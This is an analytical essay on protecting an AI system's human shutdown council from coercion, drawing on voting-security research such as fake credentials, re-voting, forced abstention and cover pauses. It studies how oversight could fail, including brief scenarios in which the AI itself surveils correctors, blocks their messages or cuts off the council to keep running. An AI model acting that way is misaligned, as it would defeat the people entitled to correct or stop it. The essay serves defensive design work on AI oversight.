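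Ruth also has to lie convincingly to a man who is holding her daughter. None of the study's participants faced a real threat, so it cannot show how many people could lie convincingly under one. A printed fake at least spares her from inventing a number while Karl watches. He may still ask how many credentials she made and where the others are. Merino and colleagues report a formal proof that a coercer cannot tell how many fakes a voter made in the booth, so Ruth can give any answer to the first question. If the council required every corrector to make several fakes, having them would not look suspicious, and correctors could post commands with their spare fakes as chaff.

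Once Ruth has activated her real credential, it is on a device, and Karl can still take her phone and demand the PIN. Merino and colleagues did not test whether people could store credentials safely for years or remember which device or password protected the real one, and they consider this an important problem for future work. Ruth could keep her real credential on a second device in a locked drawer at the office, where Karl is unlikely to find it, but she would then have to get there without him to use it.

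## The private moment every scheme assumes

Ruth escaped Karl's orders only because she had a few minutes alone at three o'clock. Coercion-resistant schemes all depend on a *private moment*, a time when the corrector can receive or use a secret without the coercer observing her.

If Karl watched Ruth continuously from before she registered until the vote closed, he would know every secret she knew and could block anything she tried to send. He could also send any command that she could, so the gate could not distinguish his commands from hers. Ruth can type a duress code in front of him only if she chose it when he was not there. A signal hidden in an encrypted message likewise needs a random number that he has not seen.

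*VoteXX Coercion Resistance for the Real World* (2021) criticises earlier voting schemes for relying on assumptions that are hard to meet in practice. Some assume that nobody can tap the channel through which a voter registers, and others assume that the coercer will not interfere with her final vote. VoteXX also assumes an untappable channel, though its designers consider this realistic.

### Before the threat or after it

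Fake credentials require at least two private moments. Ruth has to register without Karl watching, or he would know which credential was real. She then has to be alone again before the vote closes so that she can use the real one. In between, she has to hide it and lie about it. If Karl searched her office and found the device in the locked drawer, she would have no protection until she registered again.

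Voting again avoids the hiding and the lying. Ruth does what Karl orders, gives him everything he asks for, and votes again after he leaves, and only her last vote counts. Achenbach, Kempka and colleagues (2015), in *Improved Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections through Deniable Re-Voting*, point out that this works even if the coercer controls a voter completely for a time, which would defeat fake credentials. Re-voting requires *inalienable* authentication, meaning that the coercer can neither impersonate the voter nor stop her from identifying herself. If Karl left with the only card that proved who Ruth was, she could not vote again.

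Estonia, which has offered internet voting since 2005, relies on this defence. Krips and Willemson describe in *On practical aspects of coercion-resistant remote voting systems* how it dealt with coercers who stay until internet voting ends. Internet voting closed two hours before the polling stations did on the last day of advance voting. A voter who got away in those two hours could vote on paper, which cancelled her electronic vote. This did not help people who lived far from a polling station.

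A council could copy this by keeping a room open for paper commands after the electronic vote closed. But election results take effect only after voting ends, and a council may want to stop the AI as soon as it has five votes. If the gate acted on Ruth's forced vote at once, voting again an hour later could only restart the AI. The gate would therefore have to hold every command until the time for changing votes had passed, a serious drawback when the AI is doing more harm every minute.

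Voting again also has to be *deniable*, meaning that the coercer cannot tell Ruth did it. Suppose the trustees grouped each person's ballots under a code number and counted only the last one. Karl could then carry out the "1009 attack" mentioned earlier by making Ruth vote 1,009 times and looking for a group of exactly that size. If he found none, he would know that she had voted again.

Achenbach and colleagues prevent it by giving every ballot an encrypted label that records whether the same person cast a later one. The trustees mix the ballots before they open the labels, so they can discard the outdated ones without learning whose they were. As in the 2005 protocol, they must compare every pair of ballots. *VOTEAGAIN* (Lueks, Querejeta-Azurmendi and Troncoso, 2020) estimates that these comparisons would take a single processor core 1.8 years for the 176,574 voters in an Iowa Democratic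 caucus.

Their own system, VoteAgain, needs under 14 minutes on the same basis, because it hides the groups with dummy voters instead. Suppose two people have cast four ballots between them, and the coercer made one of them cast two. If she obeyed, each group contains two ballots. If she voted again, the groups contain three and one. The server adds dummy voters with three and one ballots in the first case, and two with two each in the second. Either way, the coercer sees groups of one, two, two and three.

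The server that adds the dummies can see the real groups, so voters have to trust it. A council of nine casts so few ballots that it could use the slower method, which divides that trust among several trustees. But neither method hides the total number of ballots, which could expose Ruth just as it could with fake credentials.

### Guessing a voter's history

*Thwarting Last-Minute Voter Coercion* (Giustolisi, Garjan and Schürmann, 2024) introduced Loki, a voting scheme designed to protect a voter even if the coercer stays until voting ends. Her private moment can come before or after the coercion, and she does not have to store a secret key.

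The voter's secret is her own voting history. The bulletin board keeps a separate record for each voter, and a server adds decoys to each record. Only the voter and the server know which positions in her record hold votes she cast freely. Each new ballot carries an encrypted list of those positions. The server accepts the ballot as free if the list is right; otherwise it posts the ballot but ignores it. After every ballot, the server adds a disguised copy of her last free vote, and the trustees count only the final entry.

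Suppose Ruth votes "continue" at nine in the morning, and the server later adds two decoys. Not counting copies, her record has three entries, and the correct list is "1". Karl arrives at half past five and demands the list, and she tells him it is "2". He posts "shut down" with that list. The server then adds a copy of "continue" after his entry, so her vote stands even though he stays with her until six.

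Qiao and colleagues found that Karl can get around this by guessing. If he assumes that Ruth has voted at most once, there are only four possible lists: an empty one, "1", "2" and "3". He posts "shut down" with each of them, and the server accepts the one that matches. Each additional decoy gives him only one more list to try. With 20 entries there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible histories, but only 21 in which she voted at most once.

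A later private moment may not help her either. Once the server has accepted Karl's ballot, it adds that ballot's position to the history her votes must match. Ruth does not know which of his ballots it accepted, so her own list is out of date and the server treats her next genuine vote as a forced one. To have a vote treated as genuine again, she would have to guess which ballots the server accepted, and Karl can make this harder by posting more.

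Qiao and colleagues calculated how often the attack would have succeeded if Estonia had used Loki for its 2021 local election. They chose this election because it had the most repeat voting of the five they examined, but even then 95.47% of voters voted only once. Loki's decoys are meant to imitate voters' habits, so most records would contain just one or two entries, and three guesses would usually be enough. The system divides time into steps and adds at most one ballot per step to each record, not counting the copies. The coercer succeeds at least 80.53% of the time if he starts with three or more steps left, 53.69% with two, and 26.84% with one.

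These figures are somewhat too low because the calculation multiplies once by the share of people who abstained (0.4521), where its formula requires the share who voted (0.5479). Correcting this raises the minimums to about 88.9%, 59.3% and 29.6%. Correctors would probably be as predictable as Estonian voters, since most would vote only once on a given decision.

### Why last-minute protection needs a secret

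Qiao and colleagues also prove that the problem is not peculiar to Loki. Their theorem covers protocols with these features:

- Each ballot carries a signal, possibly a blank one, that the server uses to decide whether to accept the ballot.
- The last valid ballot counts.
- The server always accepts the first signal that an honest voter sends.
- The public check of the result passes when voters have made their ballots correctly.
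- The server can judge one voter's signals without looking at anyone else's.

They believe all known coercion-resistant voting protocols fit this description. Such a protocol can resist last-minute coercion by letting the private moment fall at any time only if the voter and the authorities have agreed on a secret beforehand.

In the proof, without such a secret, Karl can make the same first ballot that Ruth would make. Her identity card does not help, because he can force her to use it. If the server would accept a second ballot of this kind, Karl leaves Ruth alone to vote and then sends his own, which replaces hers. If it would reject a second ballot, Karl votes first and the server rejects hers. He can choose the order because he decides when she is alone.

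The theorem guarantees the coercer only a more than negligible chance of success, so another protocol might do better than Loki. The theorem would not apply to a protocol that counted the first valid ballot instead of the last, but that protocol would fail against any coercer who arrived before the voter had voted.

Qiao and colleagues repair Loki by replacing the voting history with a long random credential, which the voter receives at registration. The repair again assumes that nobody is watching her at registration. If Ruth votes freely in the morning, Karl can stay with her until the vote closes, and a vote cast with the fake credential she gave him will never override hers. But the server has to decrypt each credential to check it, so whoever runs the server can see that Karl's is fake. CHide, the repaired version of the 2005 protocol, needs more computation but does not reveal the credentials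 to any single server. With nine correctors, the extra computation would be minor.

### Coercers who do not leave

If a coercer watches a voter until the polls close, voting again cannot work, and Achenbach and colleagues stress that no protocol can change this. Fake credentials fail against him too, unless she used her real one before he arrived. But even persistent coercers have blind spots, which differ from one kind to another:

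| Coercer | What he can usually observe | Where a private moment may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Her office and work computer | At home |
| Spouse | Her home, phone and daily routine | At work |
| Captor | Everything after he seizes her | Before the capture |
| Someone using spyware | Infected devices and sounds near them | Away from electronic devices |
| AI with access to cameras and devices | Most of her day, at home and at work | In a room with no sensors it can reach |

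A voter can resist a captor more easily if the decision was already under way when he seized her. Ruth could have voted at nine on a proposal published the day before, but she could not have voted in advance on an emergency that began while her captor was holding her.

Spyware is dangerous because the victim may not know about it. Ruth might go into another room, use her real credential on an infected phone, and believe that nobody had seen her. Karl would then see her defy him through the spyware. When he watches her openly, she at least knows that she has to obey for now.

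An AI would make it much easier to watch people. Lueks and colleagues argue that large-scale coercion is harder when people can vote again, because the coercer has to monitor all his victims until voting closes. In schemes that use fake credentials, he can instead target them throughout the registration period, which lasts 24 days in Spain. But an AI that already had access to the correctors' phones could follow all nine at once without hiring anybody. If it also ran the building's cameras and door locks, it would know when each of them was alone.

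### Booths that correctors have to visit

The polling booth is the oldest way to guarantee a private moment. *Rethinking Voter Coercion* (Benaloh, 2013) argues that it worked because independent observers enforced the voter's privacy, but that modern technology has made such protections largely ineffective. Krips and Willemson note that a coercer willing to walk a voter to the door of a registration booth can also make her stream video from inside.

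Merino and colleagues observe that ordinary polling practice would only forbid devices in the booth. This would not be enough for Ruth, because Karl could order her to break the rule. Guards would have to search every corrector, so that she could truthfully tell Karl they would find a hidden camera. Like ballot secrecy, the search would have to be compulsory, because Karl could order her to refuse an optional one. The council would also have to prevent the AI from accessing the room's wiring, including any lights and locks that contained sensors.

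If every corrector had to visit the booth once a week, a visit would not look suspicious. Each could vote there, replace her credential, or report a threat. Her spouse or employer would have to let her go, and a captor would have to release her for the visit or the council would notice that she had missed it. But if Karl seized Ruth at a random time, her next visit would be three and a half days away on average. Daily visits would cut the average wait to 12 hours, which would still be too long if he wanted the grid down that night.

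Merino and colleagues designed their credentials to last through several elections so that people would rarely need to visit the booth. A council worried about persistent coercers would want its correctors to visit often. The booth could sometimes travel to them, because the team built a portable kiosk that could register people for 11 hours on one 100-watt-hour battery.

### Secrets that a corrector cannot reveal

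Another approach is to give Ruth a secret that she can use but cannot tell anyone. In *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography*, Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues (2012) used *implicit learning*, in which people learn a pattern without being aware of it. A person learns a password by playing a specially designed computer game and can later use it to log in. In online experiments, participants could still authenticate themselves some time later, but could not reconstruct the password or even recognise short fragments of it.

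Karl could not get such a password out of Ruth over a video call, however badly he threatened her. But he could still make her log in and enter "shut down" herself. A commenter raised this objection in a forum discussion, *Using procedural memory to thwart "rubber-hose cryptanalysis"*. Another suggested that captors who knew the system could copy it in her cell, which might let them record what she entered. Others wondered whether stress or tiredness would change how a person performs. If so, a corrector might be unable to log in during a real emergency.

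The idea would be more useful together with the booth. If the login terminal were inside, Ruth would have the inalienable authentication that voting again requires, and she would be alone when she used it. Karl could neither take her password, because it is held in her implicit memory, nor send someone else in her place, and she could choose freely.

### Keys held in hardware

A smart card can also protect a credential by performing the cryptography itself and never releasing the key, so Karl could take the card but could not copy the key. With the smart-card version of the 2005 protocol, Ruth could give him a wrong PIN. He could still try every PIN, a risk that Krips and Willemson raise for a similar device. At five seconds per attempt, trying every four-digit PIN would take him about 14 hours, and trying every eight-digit PIN would take almost 16 years.

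Krips and Willemson also doubt that such cards are practical for elections. A representative of Gemalto, which used to supply Estonia's identity cards, told them that manufacturers are reluctant to add functions with limited use, partly because certification is slow and expensive. They call updating the software on cards already in voters' hands a nightmare. A council could easily replace nine cards, though it would still have to pay for the design and testing.

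A sealed device creates the opposite problem if someone else controls it. Some chips contain a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that runs a program even the chip's owner cannot inspect or alter. The chip can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Researchers on blockchain voting realised that vote buyers could exploit this in a DAO, an organisation whose members vote through blockchain software. A member lets the chip generate her voting key and never sees the key. The program lets her use it for other purposes but votes only as the buyer directs. The researchers call a key restricted in this way *encumbered*, and a group organised around such a program a *Dark DAO*.

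If correctors could generate their own keys, Karl could order Ruth to register one that his chip had made. Ruth would then have no key to use, however many private moments she had. An ordinary zero-knowledge proof that she knew the key would not expose the trick, because the chip could produce the proof for her.

The proposed reply is a proof of *complete knowledge*, which shows that a person has the key itself and can use it without restriction. Once Ruth has held the key in readable form, Karl cannot be sure that she kept no copy, so locking it in his chip gains him little. The registration booth works similarly, because the kiosk prints her real credential on paper before any chip of Karl's can capture it. But he must not see the paper, or he will have the key too. Complete knowledge also conflicts with the other remedies, implicit memory and sealed cards, which protect a secret by keeping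 it from the corrector herself.

### How much protection a private moment needs

A guaranteed private moment requires some of the physical security that coercion-resistant protocols were meant to avoid, including a guarded room and searches at the door, but much less than guarding each person all the time. Keeping two guards at one booth around the clock would take 336 hours of work a week, or 8.4 full-time jobs. Keeping one guard beside each of nine correctors and their 36 relatives would take 189 full-time jobs. The booth also leaves the correctors unmonitored for the rest of the week.

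With only one booth, however, a coercer would know which guards to bribe. A corrupt guard could let a camera through or hide one in the ceiling, and every corrector who used the room would be exposed without knowing it. Guards from rival organisations could check the room and each other, as election observers do, and a second booth elsewhere would limit the damage if one team failed. The booth can keep Karl from learning what Ruth did, but he could still take her daughter, because her family would have no guards.

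## Threats that stop correctors from acting

In most of the examples so far, Karl has ordered Ruth to send a particular command. He could instead order her to send nothing. This is the easiest demand he can make against an AI steward. The AI keeps running unless somebody stops it, so he gets what he wants if nobody acts. He doesn't need her credential or any knowledge of how the gate works, and one threat can cover every decision for months.

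A threatened corrector's silence would look normal, since correctors may go a year without sending a command when the AI is working well. In a council of nine that needs five votes to stop the AI, a missing vote has the same effect as a vote to continue. If exactly five members want to stop it, silencing one of them is enough to keep it running.

But Karl has to know that Ruth sent nothing by any route, and the defences against forced abstention are meant to keep him from being sure.

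### Hiding who took part

Juels and colleagues call anonymous channels a minimal requirement for any coercion-resistant scheme, because an attacker who can identify which voters took part can force people to abstain. Their reasoning supports the slightly broader rule that the coercer must not learn who took part. Anonymous channels are one way to achieve this. *You Shall not Abstain!* (Jamroga, Kim and colleagues) describes two others: adding dummy ballots to hide the real ones, and not publishing the ballots at all. Estonia does not publish them, so outsiders cannot confirm that only eligible people voted.

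### New York's voters and the secret ballot

Some historical evidence suggests that coercion and bribery shift towards getting voters to abstain once a ballot becomes secret. Turnout in the northern United States fell around the turn of the twentieth century, and historians disagreed about why. The political scientist Philip Converse argued that the secret ballot had reduced reported turnout by curbing widespread rural corruption. A rival explanation was that voters' behaviour had changed.

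Cox and Kousser (1981), in *Turnout and Rural Corruption*, tested both explanations on New York State, using turnout from 1870 to 1916 and a systematic analysis of election stories in newspapers of the period. The turnout figures gave each explanation some support, and the elections around 1890 fitted the institutional one best. According to Guenther, who reviews this research, newspaper reports of vote buying declined after the reform, while reports of paying politically unaligned voters to stay at home increased. Cox and Kousser concluded that neither explanation worked well alone and proposed a combination of the two.

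A party agent who could no longer see how people voted could still see who entered the polling station, so he might have switched from buying opponents' votes to paying opponents to stay home. An opponent who switches sides moves the margin by two votes, and one who stays home moves it by one. If an opponent paid to switch does so with probability q, the payment moves the margin by 2q votes on average. Paying him to stay home moves it by one if the agent can watch the door, so at the same price it is the better purchase whenever q is below one half. A coercer who wants an AI to keep running doesn't face this trade-off when the council needs a fixed number of votes to stop it, because he gains as much if Ruth doesn't vote as if she votes to continue.

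Newspaper reports are imperfect evidence of corruption. In *Vote Buying in Nineteenth Century US Elections*, DeBats warns that the people who alleged fraud often wanted to change the electoral rules. He quotes a 1981 assessment that the charges were "probably gross exaggerations". He does not discuss Cox and Kousser, but his warning applies to any study that relies on newspaper reports. General exaggeration would not by itself explain why one accusation became rarer and another more common. But editors may have dropped allegations that readers no longer found believable. Cox and Kousser's study is therefore better evidence of the direction of the change than of how many people took money to stay at home.

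Guenther also cites later work that found turnout fell in other states as they adopted the secret ballot. This is consistent with parties paying people to abstain, but turnout would also have fallen if people who used to sell their votes had lost interest in voting. New York's election law, as reproduced in Justia's *Giving Consideration for Franchise* (2019), forbids paying people to abstain as well as paying them to vote.

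### Dummy ballots in every corrector's name

The voting scheme KTV-Helios hides who has voted without using an anonymous channel. Each ballot a voter posts contains an encrypted number, and her vote is the sum of her numbers. Anyone else can post ballots in her name, but without her secret key they can only add zero.

Suppose 1 means "continue", 2 means "stop", and a total of zero means no vote. Karl orders Ruth to abstain, and she posts a 2 after he leaves. If he asks about the new ballot, she can say that somebody else posted a zero. If he instead stands over her while she posts a 1, she can later add another 1 to change her vote to "stop". This works only if she knows which number was posted, so it fails if he takes her key and posts a number himself.

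Jamroga and colleagues point out a small weakness. Sometimes nobody posts a dummy for a person who abstains, and her empty record proves that she abstained. The number of ballots in each record can also reveal her abstention. Adding a random number of dummies between 0 and 99 would reduce δ to 0.01, as under the 2005 protocol. That protocol used one set of dummies for the whole council, but here each corrector needs her own set, or about 450 dummies in total for a council of nine.

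Loki, the scheme that relies on a voter's own history, has a more serious version of this problem. Its server always adds at least one decoy to each voter's record. Qiao and colleagues showed in 2026 how a coercer could use this to enforce abstention. He orders the voter not to vote, then counts the ballots in her record at the end, excluding the copies that the server attaches. If he counts only one, it must be a decoy, so he knows she obeyed.

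If the decoys imitated the Estonian voters in the earlier example, 95.47% of obedient voters' records would contain a single ballot. A defiant voter's record would contain at least two, unless her vote and the decoy fell in the same time step. This would make δ about 0.95. Jamroga and colleagues judged in 2024 that Loki's decoys protected against forced abstention, but they did not calculate how many decoys each record would hold.

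To fix this, Qiao and colleagues propose that the server add a noise ballot in every time step in which a voter sends nothing, so that all records have the same length. The number of ballots then equals the number of voters multiplied by the number of steps, and each ballot requires two re-encryptions. In a one-day vote with ten-minute steps, nine correctors would generate a trivial 1,296 ballots, but a million voters would generate 144 million.

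Whoever controls the server can tell which ballots are noise, and so can still enforce abstention. Noise on the board also doesn't stop a coercer who watches Ruth's internet connection from seeing her contact the gate.

### Twelve correctors and a weekly message

Correctors can hide that contact by sending messages on a fixed schedule. Suppose the council expands to twelve members. At nine every Monday, each member's device sends the gate one encrypted message containing either "no change" or "correct". Every message is the same length, with room for the details of a correction even when there is none. Each encryption uses a fresh random number, so two encrypted "no change" messages look as different from each other as they do from a "correct" message.

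If correctors contacted the gate only when they wanted a correction, an observer would see three connections in a week when three of them wanted to pause the AI, and perhaps none for the rest of the year. Under the weekly rule, he sees twelve connections every Monday and can't tell from them who wants a correction, though he can still see whether the AI changes.

Karl now has two options. If he orders Ruth to send nothing, the council will notice the missing message within minutes and can send someone to her house. If he orders her to send "no change", he is dictating the content of a message, and the defences against that are stronger. She could enter "correct" on Sunday night while she is alone. On Monday Karl would watch her enter "no change" with a fake credential. Her device would silently ignore that entry and send only the message from Sunday night. The device also has to choose the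 random number itself, or Karl could dictate one and check the result.

Honest correctors will sometimes miss the deadline. If each of the twelve misses 2% of weeks, about twelve messages will be missing each year, and 21.5% of weeks will have at least one missing. This is tolerable because the council can usually resolve these cases with a phone call, but staff may stop taking missing messages seriously, as SOE did with its missing security checks.

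A week is also too long to wait in an emergency. Hourly messages would cut the delay to an hour at most, but the twelve correctors would then send 105,120 messages a year, so their devices would have to send "no change" automatically. Ruth's device would keep sending it even if she were locked in a cellar. The council could use automatic hourly messages as cover for urgent corrections and also require each corrector to send a weekly message personally.

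### Coercers who force people to take part

Compulsory messages make abstention impossible, but people sometimes have good reasons to abstain. Jamroga and colleagues argue that voting researchers have largely overlooked *forced participation*, in which a coercer makes someone take part.

Their main example is Poland's referendum of 15 October 2023, held on the same day as its parliamentary election. The result would be binding only if more than half of eligible voters took part, and invalid votes counted towards turnout. Opposition leaders feared the government would use the referendum to undermine the election result, so they urged people to boycott it. Voters at the polling station had to refuse the referendum ballot to boycott it, and an official recorded each refusal in the voters' register.

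Members of the local electoral commission could read the register, and in small communities most families had a friend or relative on it. Anyone who refused the ballot had very probably voted for the opposition. Some rural voters therefore had to choose between taking part in a referendum they wanted to boycott and skipping both votes. The boycott still succeeded, as turnout was 74.38% in the election but 40.91% in the referendum, too low for the result to be binding.

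Jamroga and colleagues define the two kinds of resistance in formal logic. A system resists forced participation if a voter and a coercer, even working together, cannot guarantee that she takes part and that he knows it. It resists forced abstention if they cannot guarantee that she abstains throughout and that he knows this throughout. One visible act can prove participation, while proof of abstention has to cover the whole voting period. A system can therefore have one property without the other:

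| System | Forced abstention | Forced participation |
|---|---|---|
| Visible ink on voters' fingers | Vulnerable, because the mark shows who voted | Some protection, because a voter can ink her own finger |
| Estonian internet voting | Resistant, because she can vote without telling the coercer | Vulnerable, because she can verify her ballot in front of him |
| The 2005 protocol | Vulnerable if the removal of repeats leaks information | Resistant, because she can withhold her real credential |
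| Loki | Vulnerable, because of one-ballot records | Vulnerable, because she can replace a first ballot but not withdraw it |

A council with a quorum, a minimum number of members who must vote, could face the same problem as the Polish voters. Suppose the twelve correctors can loosen the AI's restrictions by a simple majority, but only if at least nine of them vote. If seven support the change, the other five can block it by staying away. A coercer who wants the change only needs to force two of the five to vote, even if they vote against it.

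The weekly message could include a third option, "not taking part", which the gate would exclude when counting the quorum. Jamroga and colleagues describe a similar opt-out box for ballots. This option helps only if the system already hides members' choices, because otherwise a coercer could order them to select it. A secret boycott is also a weaker protest than a public one, although the gate could announce how many members had declined.

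A quorum lets members block a vote by boycotting it. Councils would want this option when a vote would give the AI more power, or when members think someone has called a vote improperly. Shutdown votes should have no quorum, because a coercer could use it to block a shutdown by keeping people away.

### AI systems that stop unless correctors renew them

The council could also make silence less useful by reversing the default, so that the AI's permission to run expires every week unless enough correctors renew it. A coercer who wanted a shutdown would then be the one who benefited from silence. No published study appears to compare the two defaults when correctors are under threat, but the main differences are simple:

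| What the coercer wants | AI runs until correctors stop it | AI stops unless correctors renew it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI keeps running | He silences correctors | He makes enough of them renew every week |
| The AI stops | He makes enough of them order a shutdown | He silences correctors |

The first row includes the AI itself, a company that profits from it, and a faction that it favours. Under a renewal rule, all of them would have to force correctors to send a particular message, and fake credentials and duress codes can counter that kind of coercion. The second row includes Karl, a hostile state and a commercial rival. They would no longer have to force anyone to issue a command, because they could shut the AI down by keeping enough correctors away from their devices until the permission expired.

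Which default is safer depends on how likely each type of coercer is and how much damage they could do. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of an attack by someone who wants a dangerous AI to keep running, which would cause 1,000 units of harm if it succeeded, and a 5% chance of an attack by someone who wants a shutdown, which would cause 100. Suppose also that an attack succeeds if the correctors' silence is enough to produce the outcome the attacker wants, and fails otherwise. The expected harm is then 10 units a year under the first default, where the AI runs until correctors stop it, and 5 under the renewal rule, where it shuts down unless they renew its permission to run. If a shutdown would instead cause 500 units of harm, because hospitals would lose power, the expected harm under the renewal rule would be 25 units a year and the first default would be safer.

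Accidents can also prevent renewal. Twelve correctors would almost never all miss the same deadline for unrelated reasons, but a storm or a network failure could stop most of them from renewing in time.

When its permission expires, the grid's AI could keep balancing supply and demand under its existing settings, but lose the ability to change its own software or take on new tasks. Karl would then gain little by silencing the council, because the power would stay on. A coercer who silenced the council to protect the AI's freedom of action would instead reduce it. But if the AI's ordinary work on the grid was causing harm, this restricted mode would let the harm continue.

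If the permission must be renewed weekly, Karl would have to hold correctors for at most seven days to make it expire. A three-month renewal period would make that much harder, but a council that wanted to stop the AI by refusing to renew might have to wait three months.

### Removing a corrector altogether

Karl does not need Ruth's obedience if he locks her up or kills her. He can see that she is not voting, however well the protocol hides her choices. The argument that secrecy removes the motive for threats does not apply either, because he is not trying to influence her decision. An AI that controlled the network could also stop her from voting by blocking her messages.

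The weekly message at least ensures that her colleagues notice. Noise ballots from a server would hide a corrector's death, since her record would still look like everyone else's. The council could appoint substitutes in advance and keep their names secret, so that removing Ruth would gain Karl only a few days.

Each corrector could also leave a sealed instruction on how the gate should count her vote if she misses two weekly messages. Suppose Karl is 90% sure that Ruth would vote to stop the AI, and believes that half of all correctors leave an instruction to stop it. Killing her would then reduce the chance of a "stop" vote from 90% to 50%, rather than to zero as it would without such instructions. But the instruction might be months old, and the gate would be using it to vote on events she knew nothing about.

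To guard against an AI that cuts off the whole council, the gate could pause the AI automatically if fewer than four of the twelve messages arrived. The AI would then stop if it blocked nine or more correctors. But if the council needed seven votes to stop it, the AI could block six, seven or eight correctors and keep running. The remaining members would see that messages were missing, but they would have to reach or replace their colleagues before they could correct the AI.

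## What a visible shutdown tells the coercer

Fake credentials, private moments and weekly messages hide what Ruth sends to the gate, but not what the AI does next. This is hardly a problem in elections, because the results rarely reveal how one person voted. *Privacy Violations in Election Results* (Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse, 2023) counts the voters in Maricopa County, Arizona, whose choices anyone could work out from the 2020 results. This is possible when everyone in a reporting group votes the same way, because the public voter file lists who voted. Reporting results by precinct would have exposed a choice made by only 19 of the county's 2,089,563 voters. Releasing every anonymous ballot would have exposed 3,492 voters, or 0.17%.

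How much a published result exposes individual voters depends mostly on the size of the group. If 70% of voters favour the leading candidate, the result for a group of 22 exposes fewer than 0.01 voters on average, but the result for a group of one always exposes its only member. An official who can shut down an AI on her own is a group of one, so everybody who sees whether the AI was shut down knows what she chose.

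### Influence and leakage are the same number

Suppose again that Ruth alone holds the shutdown authority, and Karl now wants the AI to keep running. Let p₁ be the chance that the AI stops if she orders a shutdown, and p₀ the chance that it stops if she does not. Her *influence* is the difference, x = p₁ − p₀.

If Karl suspects her whenever the AI stops, he suspects her with probability p₁ when she defied him and p₀ when she obeyed. His distinguishing advantage is therefore

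δ = p₁ − p₀ = x.

Küsters and colleagues give a general formula for δ in an ideal election that reveals only its result. The coercer compares each result's probability if the voter obeys him with its probability if she defies him. δ is the sum of the differences over all the results that defiance makes more likely. The researchers do not apply the formula to AI, but the same arithmetic works there. A shutdown decision has only two results, so the sum has a single term, x. No protocol can make δ smaller than x, because Karl can ignore everything else and watch whether the AI shuts down.

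If Ruth's command takes effect immediately and nothing else ever stops the AI, x = 1. A fake credential is then useless to her.

For voters, x is tiny. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimated x a week before the 2008 US presidential election by multiplying the chance that a voter's state would be necessary for victory by the chance of a tie there. The average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, and voters in the states where a deciding vote was most likely had about a 1 in 10 million chance. Both figures are far below the δ of one in 100,000 that the earlier kidnapping example required. Adding correctors also lowers x, but it reduces how much each corrector can do.

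### Threats tied to the outcome

Karl could also tell Ruth that her daughter will suffer if the AI stops, whoever stopped it. He would need no evidence of what Ruth did to carry out this threat, so keeping her actions secret would not protect her daughter.

Let V be the value Ruth puts on stopping the AI and H the harm Karl threatens, in the same units. If Ruth orders a shutdown, the chance that the AI stops and the chance that Karl carries out his threat both rise by x. If she cares only about outcomes, she compares xV with xH, and x cancels. She therefore orders the shutdown if V is greater than H and obeys Karl if V is smaller, whether she is the only corrector or one of a million.

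If she values acting only for its effect on the AI, then v, the value of acting freely, equals xV and shrinks along with δ. The earlier rule, that a threat can deter her only if δH > v, seemed to offer more because it treated v as fixed.

People also act for reasons that do not depend on changing the result, as many voters do. Suppose Ruth puts a value d on doing her duty, however small her influence. She then acts if xV + d > xH, which means

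d > x(H − V).

Suppose H = 1,000,000 for her daughter's life, V = 500,000, and her sense of duty is d = 10. Acting alone, with x = 1, she would need a d above 500,000 to defy Karl, so she obeys. On a council of nine where each of the other members is equally likely to vote either way, x is about 0.27 and she would need about 137,000. With the influence of an average American voter in 2008, she would need only 0.008. Her d of 10 is enough only if x is below 1 in 50,000.

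Getting x down to 1 in 50,000 would take roughly 50,000 correctors or more, unless the result was a foregone conclusion. *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024) quotes a proof by the philosopher Toby Ord that in a contested election, the chance of casting the deciding vote can't be much lower than one divided by the number of voters.

Ord is more optimistic about V because the total benefit of a good result grows with the number of people it affects, which can make up for a tiny chance of deciding the result. If Ruth counts the benefit to everyone on the grid, V may exceed H, and she would defy Karl even without a sense of duty. But few people weigh their own child against strangers in this way, so a council should not rely on it.

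An outcome-tied threat also gives Ruth a reason to do more than vote, even if the ballot is secret. If her daughter is safe only while the AI runs, she has a motive to argue against a shutdown and to persuade colleagues whom Karl has never contacted.

Any remedy for the lone corrector must change what Karl can see of the outcome or when he can see it. The possibilities below are simple models whose figures do not come from tests on real systems.

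### Random pauses as cover

A *cover event* is a pause that happens for reasons unrelated to any corrector, so that real ones stand out less. Suppose a secret lottery pauses the AI on a share c of days, and a lottery pause looks exactly like one that Ruth orders. If she obeys Karl and sends nothing, he still sees a pause on any given day with probability c. If she defies him, he sees one for certain, so

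δ = 1 − c.

The result is the same if Karl demands a pause and Ruth refuses, since the lottery produces one anyway with probability c.

This is a very poor tradeoff. Pausing the AI on one day in ten would lose 36 days of service a year and leave δ at 0.9. Reducing δ to 0.1 would mean running the AI for only 36 days a year, and people who can do without it that often may not need it at all.

Cover works much better when a correction can wait. Suppose Karl forbids any pause for 30 days, and Ruth can act on any of them. If a lottery pauses the AI on 10% of days, he expects about three pauses even if Ruth obeys. If he suspects her whenever he counts four or more, he will suspect her only about 21 percentage points more often when she defies him than when she obeys. Randomly timed one-hour pauses, averaging three a month, would give a similar δ of about 0.22 while stopping the AI for only about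 three hours a month.

But a one-hour pause can hide only a correction that takes an hour or less, such as restoring an earlier setting. If Ruth shuts the AI off for good, Karl can tell by checking whether it comes back after the hour.

Cover pauses do not help against an outcome-tied threat either. They reduce Ruth's influence over whether the AI stops that day to 1 − c, but this factor still cancels from both sides of her decision. A cover pause could also cause her daughter to be hurt on a day when Ruth did exactly what Karl asked.

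### Waiting until the coercer has lost his hold

Delaying a shutdown is one of the few measures that also weakens a threat tied to whether the shutdown happens. Hostages are hard to hide for long. If the shutdown took effect only after Karl had released Ruth's family or the police had found them, he could not punish her for it in the same way.

Suppose the gate waits a random time of up to 30 days before acting on a shutdown order, and Karl can hold the family for three days after she sends it. The chance that the AI stops while he still has them is 3/30, so δ = 0.1. Reducing δ to one in 100,000 would require a maximum delay of 300,000 days, or more than 800 years. A fixed delay of four days would give δ = 0 against a coercer who is certain to leave after three, but Karl could read the rule and plan to hold the family for five. He might also threaten to come back, and a state or a colleague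 can wait out almost any delay.

A delay prevents Ruth from giving a coercer the shutdown he wants tonight, but it also leaves a dangerous AI running. With a random delay of up to 30 days, the average wait is 15 days.

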